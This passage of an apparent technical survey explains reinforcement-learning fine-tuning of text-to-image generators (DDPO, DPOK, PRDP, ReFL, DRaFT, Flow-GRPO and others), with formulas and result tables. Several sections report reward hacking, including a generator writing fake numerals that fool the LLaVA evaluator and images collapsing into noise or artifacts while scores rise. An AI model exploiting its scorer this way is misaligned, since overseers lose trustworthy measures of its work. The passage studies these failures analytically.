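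Black and colleagues report that the new style also appeared in pictures of animals outside the training list and, slightly less strongly, in pictures of everyday objects. A developer therefore doesn't need a training prompt for everything the generator may have to draw. One would expect this transfer if training had mostly taught a general style, which can apply to a teapot as easily as to a horse.

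### A reward from a vision-language model

The fourth reward was for matching the prompt, and it needed no human ratings of generated images. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image. The reward was the similarity in meaning between that description and the original prompt, as measured by BERTScore.

Each prompt combined one of the 45 animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. Black and colleagues chose these activities because Stable Diffusion often failed to depict them. The pictures matched their prompts much better as training progressed.

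For some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike, the original model had never succeeded. A policy gradient can only reinforce what the generator produces, so training on the dolphin prompt alone would probably have failed. The model improved on it because all the prompts share one network, and what the generator learned from bears and dogs on bikes carried over.

Black and colleagues end by suggesting that, given a good reward function, someone could train a diffusion model by reinforcement learning from the start, without pretraining on images. Nobody had tried this at the time. It seems unlikely to work for images, because an untrained generator would fail at even the easiest prompts and so have no successes to learn from.

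The model's abilities also transferred to activities other than the three used in training. Black and colleagues show a dog doing laundry, a parrot driving a car and a duck taking an exam. The abilities transferred much less to inanimate subjects, such as a tree riding a bike.

During training, the pictures also became more like cartoons, which nobody had intended. Black and colleagues suspect this happened because the pretraining images show animals doing human things more often in illustrations than in photographs, which would make a bear washing dishes easiest to draw in the style of a children's book. If they are right, the same shift could explain part of the transfer, because a model that has moved toward that style would also draw a duck taking an exam more easily.

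### Training for too long

Black and colleagues report that with all four rewards, training the generator to raise its score eventually destroyed any meaningful content in the pictures. With the reward for large files, the animals turned into random noise, which is about the hardest thing to compress. The scoring program measured file size correctly throughout, but the reward had no term for whether the pictures still showed animals, which the researchers also wanted.

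A different kind of failure appeared when the team trained the generator to draw a requested number of animals, again using LLaVA to evaluate the images. The generator learned to write text in the picture that loosely resembled the right number, and LLaVA accepted these images as correct. Researchers call this a typographic attack. This time LLaVA's evaluation was wrong, and the generator learned to exploit the error during training without anyone designing an attack.

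Black and colleagues knew of no general-purpose way to prevent such overoptimization. For the sample images in their paper, they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the pictures noticeably deteriorated, so a person still had to judge the images to decide when to stop.

### DPOK and the KL penalty

Fan and colleagues developed DPOK independently at about the same time. It treats denoising as the same kind of decision process but adds the KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on ImageReward, at first training a separate model for each prompt.

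The four prompts tested color (a green rabbit), composition (a cat and a dog), counting (four wolves in a park) and location (a dog on the moon). For comparison, the team also fine-tuned models with a supervised, reward-weighted method, using 20,000 images from the original generator, the same number that reinforcement learning used. The reinforcement learning models earned higher ImageReward scores, and eight human raters preferred their images for both quality and match to the prompt. The supervised models often produced over-saturated colors.

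This agrees with Black and colleagues' result and supports the case for scoring fresh images during training. It doesn't test the derivation itself, because the two methods differ in several ways.

Fan and colleagues also trained on the prompt "Four roses". The original model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a bourbon brand. After training it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.64 means people would be expected to choose the new picture about 84% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since training against a score tends to inflate it, but the change from whiskey to flowers is easy to verify by looking at the pictures.

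When the team trained the green-rabbit model without the penalty, the colors became over-saturated and some shapes looked unnatural. Black and colleagues had left the penalty out of DDPO, citing evidence from language models that it may do no more than stopping training early.

Deng and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in their own method, using the LAION predictor as the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the generator ignored its prompts, as it had with DDPO, and scored even higher than DDPO. With $\beta = 10$, it improved the aesthetic score and still drew the right animals. This shows that a strong enough penalty helps, but it doesn't show that a penalty works better than stopping early, because the DDPO run they compared it with ran for the full 250 rounds.

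### From 45 prompts to a million

A general-purpose generator has to handle whatever people type, but the first experiments used few prompts. DDPO's largest set had 398. Fan and colleagues used up to 183, and with that set the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 without a drop in the predicted aesthetic score. However, they found that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning.

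When Deng and colleagues tested DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, with HPSv2 as the reward, the pictures became irrelevant to their prompts or turned into meaningless noise. The table gives average HPSv2 scores for the original model, for DDPO and for Deng and colleagues' own method.

| Generator | Trained and tested on 45 animal prompts | Trained on over 100,000 prompts, tested on some of them | Same training, tested on new photo prompts |
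|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 0.2855 | 0.2685 | 0.2750 |
| DDPO | 0.3398 | 0.2464 | 0.2093 |
| PRDP | 0.3471 | 0.3175 | 0.3159 |

The team traces the breakdown to the per-prompt running averages. With 512 images per round, 1,000 rounds and 100,000 prompts, each prompt comes up about five times in the whole run, which is too few for a reliable average. DDPO then uses one average for the entire batch, which brings back the problem of the ants and the peacocks. When the team removed the per-prompt averages from the 45-animal experiment, training became unstable there too.

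Their alternative, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP), does without an average. It starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each path's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For the ideal generator $p^*$, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p^*(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0, c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c)$$

where $Z(c)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, but it is the same for every image made from one prompt. Subtracting the equation for image $b$ from the equation for image $a$ removes it:

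$$\log \frac{p^*(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log \frac{p^*(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

PRDP trains the generator by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides. This trains the changes in the generator's probabilities to predict which of two pictures scored higher, and by how much. Deng and colleagues prove that a generator that predicts every difference perfectly is the ideal solution.

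The new loss was also unstable without clipping, even on 45 prompts. It worked much better when trained on fresh images than on a fixed set of 51,200 from the original model. Training on fresh images caught up with training on the fixed set after about 10 of 100 rounds and kept improving.

PRDP's advantage over DDPO in the large experiment may come partly from comparing several images of the same prompt. In each round, PRDP generated eight images for each of 64 prompts, while DDPO generated about one for each of 512 prompts. DDPO might have done better if it had also generated several images per prompt and used each group's average reward as its baseline.

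Work at Pinterest also suggests that the missing per-prompt averages are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts and a DDPO-style objective. They normalized the rewards over each batch, which Deng and colleagues blame for the instability, yet the reward rose steadily and leveled off after about 1,000 steps. Their batches were larger, at 2,048 images, and they added the original denoising loss as a second term, so the generator kept learning from real pictures while being trained to increase the reward. Without this term, the images became grainy and less realistic.

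The extra term weakens any claim that the method needs no data, because it drew on 12 million web images that the team had selected with the LAION aesthetics predictor. The run also took 12 hours on 128 data-center GPUs, whereas Black's later implementation of DDPO runs on a single GPU using less than 10 GB of memory.

Human raters preferred the Pinterest model's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time. That is a large margin, but the raters' instructions closely followed the ImageReward annotation guide, so their standards were much the same as the reward's.

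Training on ImageReward alone also had a side effect: it made the skin tones of people in the generated pictures less evenly distributed. Zhang and colleagues measured the distribution over four skin-tone categories, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and 0.87 means that everyone falls into one category. The figure rose from 0.567 to 0.659. They then trained a model on three rewards together: ImageReward, an object detector's confidence that everything in the prompt was present, and the evenness of skin tones across each group of 16 images. This lowered the figure to 0.499 and kept most of the gain in ImageReward, averaging 0.701 against 0.783 for the model trained on that reward alone.

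## DRaFT and ReFL: following the gradient of the reward

DDPO uses only the score for each image. But ImageReward, PickScore and the LAION predictor are neural networks, so a program can also calculate how the score would change if the red, green or blue value of any pixel increased slightly. For a 512×512 image, this gives 786,432 numbers. Reward backpropagation passes them back through the denoising steps to find how each of the generator's weights should change to raise the score.

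### From pixels to weights

Write one step of a sampler that adds no fresh noise as $x_{t-1} = f_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The finished image depends on the weights through every step, so the chain rule gives a sum over steps:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r$$

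The last factor in the formula lists the desired changes to the finished image. The middle factor converts these into changes to the noisy image after step $t$, and the first factor converts those into changes to the weights.

A policy gradient uses trial and error to find the direction that increases the reward. In an idealized case with one denoising step, a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, and a score that rises steadily in one fixed direction, backpropagation finds that direction exactly from a single image. A policy gradient multiplies the sampler's random noise by the resulting reward, and even with a perfect baseline it needs about 16,000 images before the random error shrinks to the size of the true gradient.

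Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) note in *ReDiF* that backpropagation and policy gradients estimate the same gradient on average over the same randomized sampling process. The estimates differ in how noisy they are and in how much memory and computation they need. Backpropagation must store or recompute the calculations of every step it passes through, while a policy gradient can handle one step at a time.

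Backpropagation also needs a scorer that has a gradient. A person's verdict has none, and neither does the size of a JPEG file.

### ReFL: scoring an unfinished image

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, sends the gradient through only one sampling step. At any step, the network's prediction can be used to estimate the finished image. Xu and colleagues scored these estimates with ImageReward throughout 40-step runs. Up to step 15, every estimate scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, some good images began to score higher than the rest, and after step 30 the scores generally separated the good images from the bad.

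ReFL picks one of the last ten sampling steps at random. It runs the sampler up to that step without tracking gradients, takes the step with tracking on, predicts the finished image, and sends the reward score's gradient back through that step alone. When ReFL's developers tried always using the final step, training was very unstable and the results were bad.

To slow overfitting, ReFL adds the ordinary pretraining loss. Half of each batch of 128 was used for this loss, with captioned images from a 625,000-image subset of LAION's web collection chosen by aesthetic score. ReFL as published therefore still trains on target images.

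Human judges preferred ReFL's pictures to those of untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.5% of comparisons on 90 deliberately difficult prompts, about the same as on ordinary user prompts. On the user prompts, a supervised method that labels disliked training images as "weird" beat the untuned model in 55.2% of comparisons, so the gain from using the gradient was modest.

### DRaFT: through the whole chain, or only its end

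*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), a Google DeepMind method that scores the finished image instead of a guess at it. In its basic form, DRaFT passes the reward's gradient back through all 50 sampling steps.

Ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the output of every layer at every step in memory. DRaFT uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only the noisy image that enters each step and recomputes the layer outputs when the backward pass reaches that step. This saves memory but requires more computation.

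Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small adapters beside them. A layer that computed $W_0 x$ now computes $W_0 x + BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and outputs, $W_0$ has 1.6 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 20,480. Training needs weight gradients and optimizer state only for the adapters.

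Clark and colleagues also tried DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last $K$ sampling steps. With $K=1$, it doesn't need checkpointing. The table shows average scores on the HPSv2 benchmark after 10,000 training steps with HPSv2 as the reward.

| Generator | Where the gradient goes | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | – | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 | all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
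| DRaFT-30 | last 30 steps | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 steps | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 steps | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | last step | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | last step, repeated with fresh noise | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | one random late step | 0.3427 |

The full gradient is exact, but it trained the worst model. Backpropagating through each extra step multiplies the gradient by another matrix. If each multiplication lengthened it by 10%, fifty would make it 117 times as long. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded as $K$ grew, and that beyond 30 steps they were almost perpendicular to the one-step gradient. Capping their length helped DRaFT-50, but it still did worse than versions that backpropagated through fewer steps.

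Training on the last sampling step alone can change the whole image because every step uses the same adapters. In a test that switched the adapters on only for the final steps, the images did not change substantially unless at least 10 to 20 steps used them.

Xu and colleagues found training on the final step unstable, but DRaFT-1 does it successfully. The adapters may explain part of the difference, since they restrict how the network can change.

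DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, gets more training signal from each finished image by adding a little fresh noise, removing it in one step, and scoring the result. Doing this twice per image made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with roughly 10% more computation.

### How much faster than DDPO?

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raises the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the same 45 animal prompts. DDPO reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images, so a method 200 times faster would need about 250 to match it. Clark and colleagues used results from Black's rerun of DDPO instead of the published curve because of the bug in DDPO's original aesthetic reward.

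The advantage was much smaller when Zhang and colleagues ran their own versions of DRaFT and ReFL on the same 1.5 million prompts as their policy gradient. DRaFT converged in 8.4 hours and ReFL in 6.9, while the policy gradient took 12.1. DRaFT needed about 4,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for the policy gradient. The number of scored images a method needs on 45 prompts is evidently a poor guide to the computing time it needs on a broad set.

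### Lost diversity and the look of each reward

When Clark and colleagues trained image generators to raise the aesthetic score, the generators first made better pictures and then produced only very similar, high-scoring ones. Randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units during training did not prevent this.

Different rewards led to different styles. Training on HPSv2 generally produced more colorful and less photorealistic images. A generator trained on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score made more detailed pictures, sometimes even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The same generator almost always correctly drew a raccoon washing dishes, while the original model did so less than half the time.

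Much of the gain was specific to the reward model used in training. Training with DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by 0.018, about a quarter of the rise from training on HPSv2 itself.

Clark and colleagues found a way to undo some of the overfitting with little compute. After training, they multiply the adapters by a number below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original. In their tests, this preserved more of the gain on a second scorer than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. They used 0.75 for the generator trained on a mix of rewards.

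### Do gradients make reward hacking worse?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients. This is plausible because image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which follow the classifier's gradient to make small pixel changes that change its output. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by rewarding a generator when a classifier mistook its bears, dogs and mice for cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures.

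In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.290 against 0.845 for the policy gradient, but human raters ranked it fourth of five methods and the policy gradient first. ReFL's images were over-detailed, with fine-grained noise. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from using the reward's gradient and how much from pushing the score further.

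DRaFT makes a fairer comparison, because its score of 0.818 was close to the policy gradient's. Raters ranked it third, and its aesthetic score fell below the untuned model's. But DRaFT's published recipe doesn't include the real images that kept the policy gradient's pictures from turning grainy, and their absence could explain much of its disadvantage.

Policy-gradient training also leads to reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a policy-gradient run on HPSv2 in which image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the reward kept rising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic, artifact-heavy images across a wide range of rewards. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* found that Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow-matching models,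 drifted in style and eventually produced grid-like patterns that came and went during training. The paper attributes this to noisy updates that push the generator in random directions the reward doesn't penalize. If so, the imprecision of policy gradients is itself a cause of damage.

An experiment in the same work comes closer to isolating the gradient's effect. The work's method makes two slightly different images from the same starting noise and trains every denoising step toward the better one, without using the scorer's gradient. The researchers then replaced the difference between the images with the scorer's actual gradient. The best score on a separate test of prompt matching fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.7. When they also backpropagated that gradient through the sampling steps, the score fell to 68.8, below Flow-GRPO's 79.6. Poor prompt matching is only one symptom of reward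 hacking, but by this measure the scorer's gradient did little harm until it was backpropagated through the sampler.

Comparisons of DRaFT or ReFL with policy-gradient methods should be made at equal reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that a KL penalty slows the growth of the reward, so a penalized run may look better partly because its reward has risen less. A slow policy-gradient method has the same advantage if both methods run for the same number of steps.

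Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, accept the comparison with adversarial attacks but keep the gradients. They blame places where the reward is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image makes the score drop steeply:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $\rho$ is its largest allowed size. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, which they used as proxies for human preference. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because sharpness and quality could both change over training without one causing the other.

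One remedy for reward hacking is to raise the worst score in a small neighborhood of the image. The program moves the image a short distance in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then computes the gradient there. It does the same with the generator's weights. In a DRaFT-LV run where ordinary training raised the HPSv2 score while other scores fell, this version improved all of them. If the result holds up with human judges, reward hacking depends more on the choice of gradient than on the use of gradients in general.

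### Moving images instead of reweighting them

*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) describes Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps, a method that uses reward gradients but replaces the KL penalty. A flow map is a network trained to jump between any two points on a flow-matching model's path from noise to image, so it can make an image in one to four evaluations instead of dozens.

Under a KL penalty, the ideal solution only reweights the original model's images. Two images with equal scores keep the same relative frequency, and an image the original almost never made needs a huge factor to become common. The new method penalizes how far training changes the velocities. Each starting noise $x$ then goes to the image $y$ that maximizes

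$$\lambda\, r(y) - c(x, y), \qquad c(x,y) = \min_u\, \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\, dt$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward and $u_t$ is the extra velocity, added to the original model's, that steers $x$ to $y$. The penalty therefore allows the generator to move an image toward a better one even if the original rarely produced anything like the result.

Mammadov and colleagues first tried backpropagating the objective directly, but this failed through a kind of reward hacking in which the long jumps scored higher while the network's velocities didn't follow the corresponding path. They now use a frozen copy of the network to jump from noise to a random intermediate point, and from there to a finished image. They calculate which change at the intermediate point would raise the reward minus the steering cost, and train the velocity there to include that change. A second loss keeps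 the jumps consistent with the velocities.

For their large experiments, they used the reward's gradient at the finished image directly, without backpropagating it through the jump. This improved both reward and diversity, which fits the earlier evidence that the problem comes from backpropagating through the sampler.

The table compares generators that start from the same flow map, are trained on HPSv2, and are sampled with 50 steps. Adjoint Matching is an earlier gradient-based method that uses the KL-penalized objective. The last column shows how much the images differ from one another.

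| Generator | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.274 | 21.58 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

The new method lost about twice as much diversity as Flow-GRPO but gained more than four times as much reward. It also did better on the two scorers it hadn't trained on, which would be surprising if it had only exploited flaws specific to HPSv2. But all three scorers may share some flaws, and only human judges could rule that out.

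Mammadov and colleagues matched Flow-GRPO's best reward with 280 times less compute, and Adjoint Matching's with 47 times less. These figures exclude the compute used to make the flow map, and a developer who starts from an ordinary flow-matching model would have to make one first.

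## Flow-GRPO: comparing images within a group

DDPO depends on a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Flow-matching models, now the dominant kind of image generator, normally use samplers that add none. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al., 2025) adds noise to their sampling during training, then compares each image with others made from the same prompt.

### Adding noise to a noiseless path

DDPO learns by making some denoising steps more probable and others less so, but each step in a flow-matching model has only one possible outcome. Only the starting noise is random. Different noise still produces different pictures for a scorer to compare, but the probability of that noise doesn't depend on the network's weights.

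Sampling runs from $t=1$ (pure noise) to $t=0$ (a clean picture). Let $h$ be the length of a step, which is 0.1 if there are ten equal ones. The ordinary step subtracts $h$ times the predicted velocity $v_\theta$. Flow-GRPO replaces it with

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;z, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. The constant $a$ is the same for the whole run, and Liu and colleagues use 0.7. The network's estimate of the noise already in the image is $\hat\epsilon_\theta = x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$. The third term removes a little of that noise to compensate for the new noise.

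Halfway through, at $t=0.5$, a step of 0.1 should reduce the noise in the blend from 0.5 to 0.4. The sampler removes extra noise, leaving 0.351, and then adds fresh noise of size 0.221. Independent noises combine by their squares, so the total is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2}$, or 0.415, slightly above the target of 0.4. With steps a quarter as long, the total is 0.476 against a target of 0.475.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very short steps, the added noise makes individual paths random but leaves the distribution of noisy images at every $t$ the same as under the original sampler. Developers can therefore train the model with added noise and generate images without it. In the team's tests, 40-step images made with and without the noise were visually indistinguishable.

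When the noise level $a$ was 0.1, the reward rose slowly because the images in a group differed too little. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it to 1.0 didn't help further. Even more noise ruined the images, so they all received zero reward and training failed.

### Scoring a group against itself

For each prompt, the generator makes a group of $G$ images, 24 in these experiments. The advantage of image $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

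$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has four images with scores of 21.0, 21.5, 22.0 and 23.5. The average is 22.0 and the standard deviation is 0.935, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth image's denoising steps more probable and the first two images' steps less probable. The third image affects the update only through the KL penalty.

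Flow-GRPO uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. GRPO needs less memory than PPO because it uses the group's average reward in place of the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Each average comes from a single group, so the method doesn't need to see a prompt more than once. This avoids the trouble that DDPO's running averages had with large prompt sets.

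Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify scorer error. Scores of 21.95, 21.975, 22.0 and 22.075 would give the same four advantages as the earlier scores, although the differences are a twentieth as large and may be only scorer error. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's implementation actually divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group of nearly tied scores has a correspondingly small influence.

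The full objective combines the advantages with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,i,\,t}\Big[\min\big(w_t^i \hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t^i, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^i\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the prompts $c$, the images $i$ in each group and the denoising steps $t$. As in DDPO, the ratio $w_t^i$ is a step's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping range is $\delta$, and the strength of the penalty is $\beta$.

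The penalty $\mathrm{KL}_t^i$ applies to each step, as in DPOK. The steps that the current generator and the original model would take from the same noisy image are Gaussian distributions with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their centers, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2} \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

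The penalty is thus a weighted squared difference between two velocity predictions. At $t=0.5$, with $h=0.1$ and $\sigma_t=0.7$, the weight is 0.158.

### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Generating images takes most of the compute in this kind of training. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images made in 10 steps, then returned to the usual 40 for testing. This made training more than four times faster on all three tasks without lowering the final reward. Cutting to 5 steps did not consistently help and sometimes slowed training.

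The generator mostly doesn't learn the blurred details and shifted colors of the 10-step images, because every image in the group has them and the advantages depend only on which images are better. A preference between two compositions can stay the same despite a good deal of blur, though less blur is presumably enough to change a preference about fine texture.

### The PickScore experiment

Liu and colleagues trained the model on three rewards, in separate runs on 24 data-center GPUs. The first was PickScore, which learned from users' choices in a web app. The second came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the requested objects, counts, colors and positions. The third measured how accurately the model wrote a given text on a sign.

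The table shows each task score before and after training. The last three columns are averages on a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA is a network that rates visible damage such as distortion and ruined texture, and cleaner images score higher.

| Reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
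| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Written text | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Written text | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |

Dropping the penalty raised PickScore by a tenth of a point and left the quality scores about as high as before. But the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. With the penalty, the images stayed varied. The quality scores didn't reflect this difference because each is computed from one image at a time.

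The GenEval run failed in the opposite way. Without the penalty, the generator did just as well on prompts such as "four giraffes", but image quality, as measured by DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The reward depended only on whether the detector found the right objects, so it didn't penalize the drop in quality. PickScore does respond to visual quality, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it overlaps with the quality metrics, which would explain why those metrics held up in the PickScore run.

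DDPO's developers had omitted the penalty because it might do no more than stopping early. With the penalty, the GenEval run reached the same task score as without it and kept its image quality, but training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Their comparison at equal reward is better evidence than earlier experiments offered, but it would be even stronger with quality scores from when the unpenalized run first reached 0.95.

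The penalty doesn't preserve all the variety, however. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the released GenEval models and found that even in the one trained with the penalty, the average difference between images generated from the same prompt had fallen by a third. Part of that drop is harmless, since images that don't match the prompt vary more than images that do.

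The penalty also preserves some of the original model's mistakes. For the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The model trained with the penalty still draws the toy. The model trained without it draws the animal and passes, but it puts the same pale background behind everything. Its results also got markedly worse on ten of the 553 test prompts, compared with one for the penalized model.

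### Rewards against selected images

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare Flow-GRPO with three other ways to use the same scorer. At each training step, every method generated groups of the same size. The methods differed in what they did with the scores:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the generator on the best image in each group.
- **Reward-weighted regression** trained it on all the images, with more weight on those that scored higher.
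- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** used the best image and the worst as a pair.

DPO trains a generator on pairs of images, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the original model. It needs no separate reward model if people have labeled the pairs, because it treats the change in an image's log-probability as the reward:

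$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{\text{preferred}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{preferred}})} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{\text{rejected}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from ImageReward, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio replacing the score. For diffusion and flow models, the probabilities must be approximated from the denoising error. In this experiment, the scorer rather than a person chose the pairs.

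Each alternative had an offline version, which took all its images from the original model, and an online version, which switched to the newly trained model every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat all of them by a wide margin on both PickScore and GenEval. Online DPO came second, though its training could collapse if $\beta$ was too small. Supervised fine-tuning improved over time. Reward-weighted regression did not, which agrees with Black and colleagues' earlier findings.

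A later experiment shows how much the fresh images contribute. Luo (2026), in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, trained the same model on PickScore with one method, first offline and then online. The score rose from 21.72 to 22.26 offline and to 24.08 online, more than four times the offline gain. DPO on offline pairs reached 21.87.

Supervised fine-tuning on the best image in each group is curated fine-tuning in which a scorer, rather than a person, picks the images. The comparison therefore suggests that using a scorer only to pick images wastes information. Selection keeps one image out of 24, so the model learns nothing from the lower scores of the other 23. It also treats the best image the same way whether it was excellent or only the least bad.

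The experiment doesn't settle whether a reward can replace a human curator. All the training images came from the generator, while a human-curated set like Emu's can include professional photographs better than anything the generator makes. The experiment also compared the methods on PickScore, the same score they were trained to raise, so the method that raises it fastest may also be the fastest at exploiting its errors.

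### How much of the gain is selection?

Zhang and Liu tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a generator's best pictures more frequent, in which case a user could get the same result by making many images and keeping the best. Using the GenEval model, they generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts that had not appeared in training, and counted an image as correct only if the detector confirmed every detail. The original model got 51% of images correct, and the trained model got 91%.

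For single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colors, training mostly made the model more reliable. The original model drew at least one correct picture for 347 of the 353 prompts in these categories. One image from the trained model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. This matches what Dai and colleagues suspected about curated fine-tuning.

For spatial relations, by contrast, training raised the share of correct images from 16% to 94%. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the original model produced a correct image for only 89% of the prompts. On the 31 prompts that the original model never got right in 32 tries, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the trained model was right 93% of the time.

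If every image in a group puts the cup on the wrong side, the model can't learn from that group how to put it on the correct side. It must therefore have learned this from other prompts, as with DDPO's dolphin on a bike. Zhang and Liu think this happens if many prompts fail for the same reason and the model already succeeds on some of them. Prompts about relations fit that description and also made up 41% of the training samples.

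Using the same detector to pick the best of eight images from the original model recovered 41% of the gain from training on spatial relations and 90% of the gain on everything else. A developer willing to make eight images for each one delivered could skip much of the training.

Zhang and Liu also ran their own training on relation prompts to see when the new ability appears. After 26,000 images, the generator was a little more reliable but still failed almost all the prompts that the original generator could not solve. After 78,000, it solved those prompts 45% of the time if both objects had appeared in training and 14% if neither had. An early rise in reward is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned anything new.

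The method needs a criterion that a picture either meets or misses, so it can't be applied directly to beauty. But the results suggest checking whether a trained generator's best pictures are better than the best of many from the original generator.

### DiffusionNFT: adding noise to finished images

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the finished images and their scores but no record of the denoising steps. It blends each image with fresh noise, as in pretraining, and trains the network to predict the velocity. Researchers call adding noise to an image the forward process.

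The ordinary loss would make every image more likely, including the bad ones. DiffusionNFT first converts the score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the average for the prompt. It then uses two velocities:

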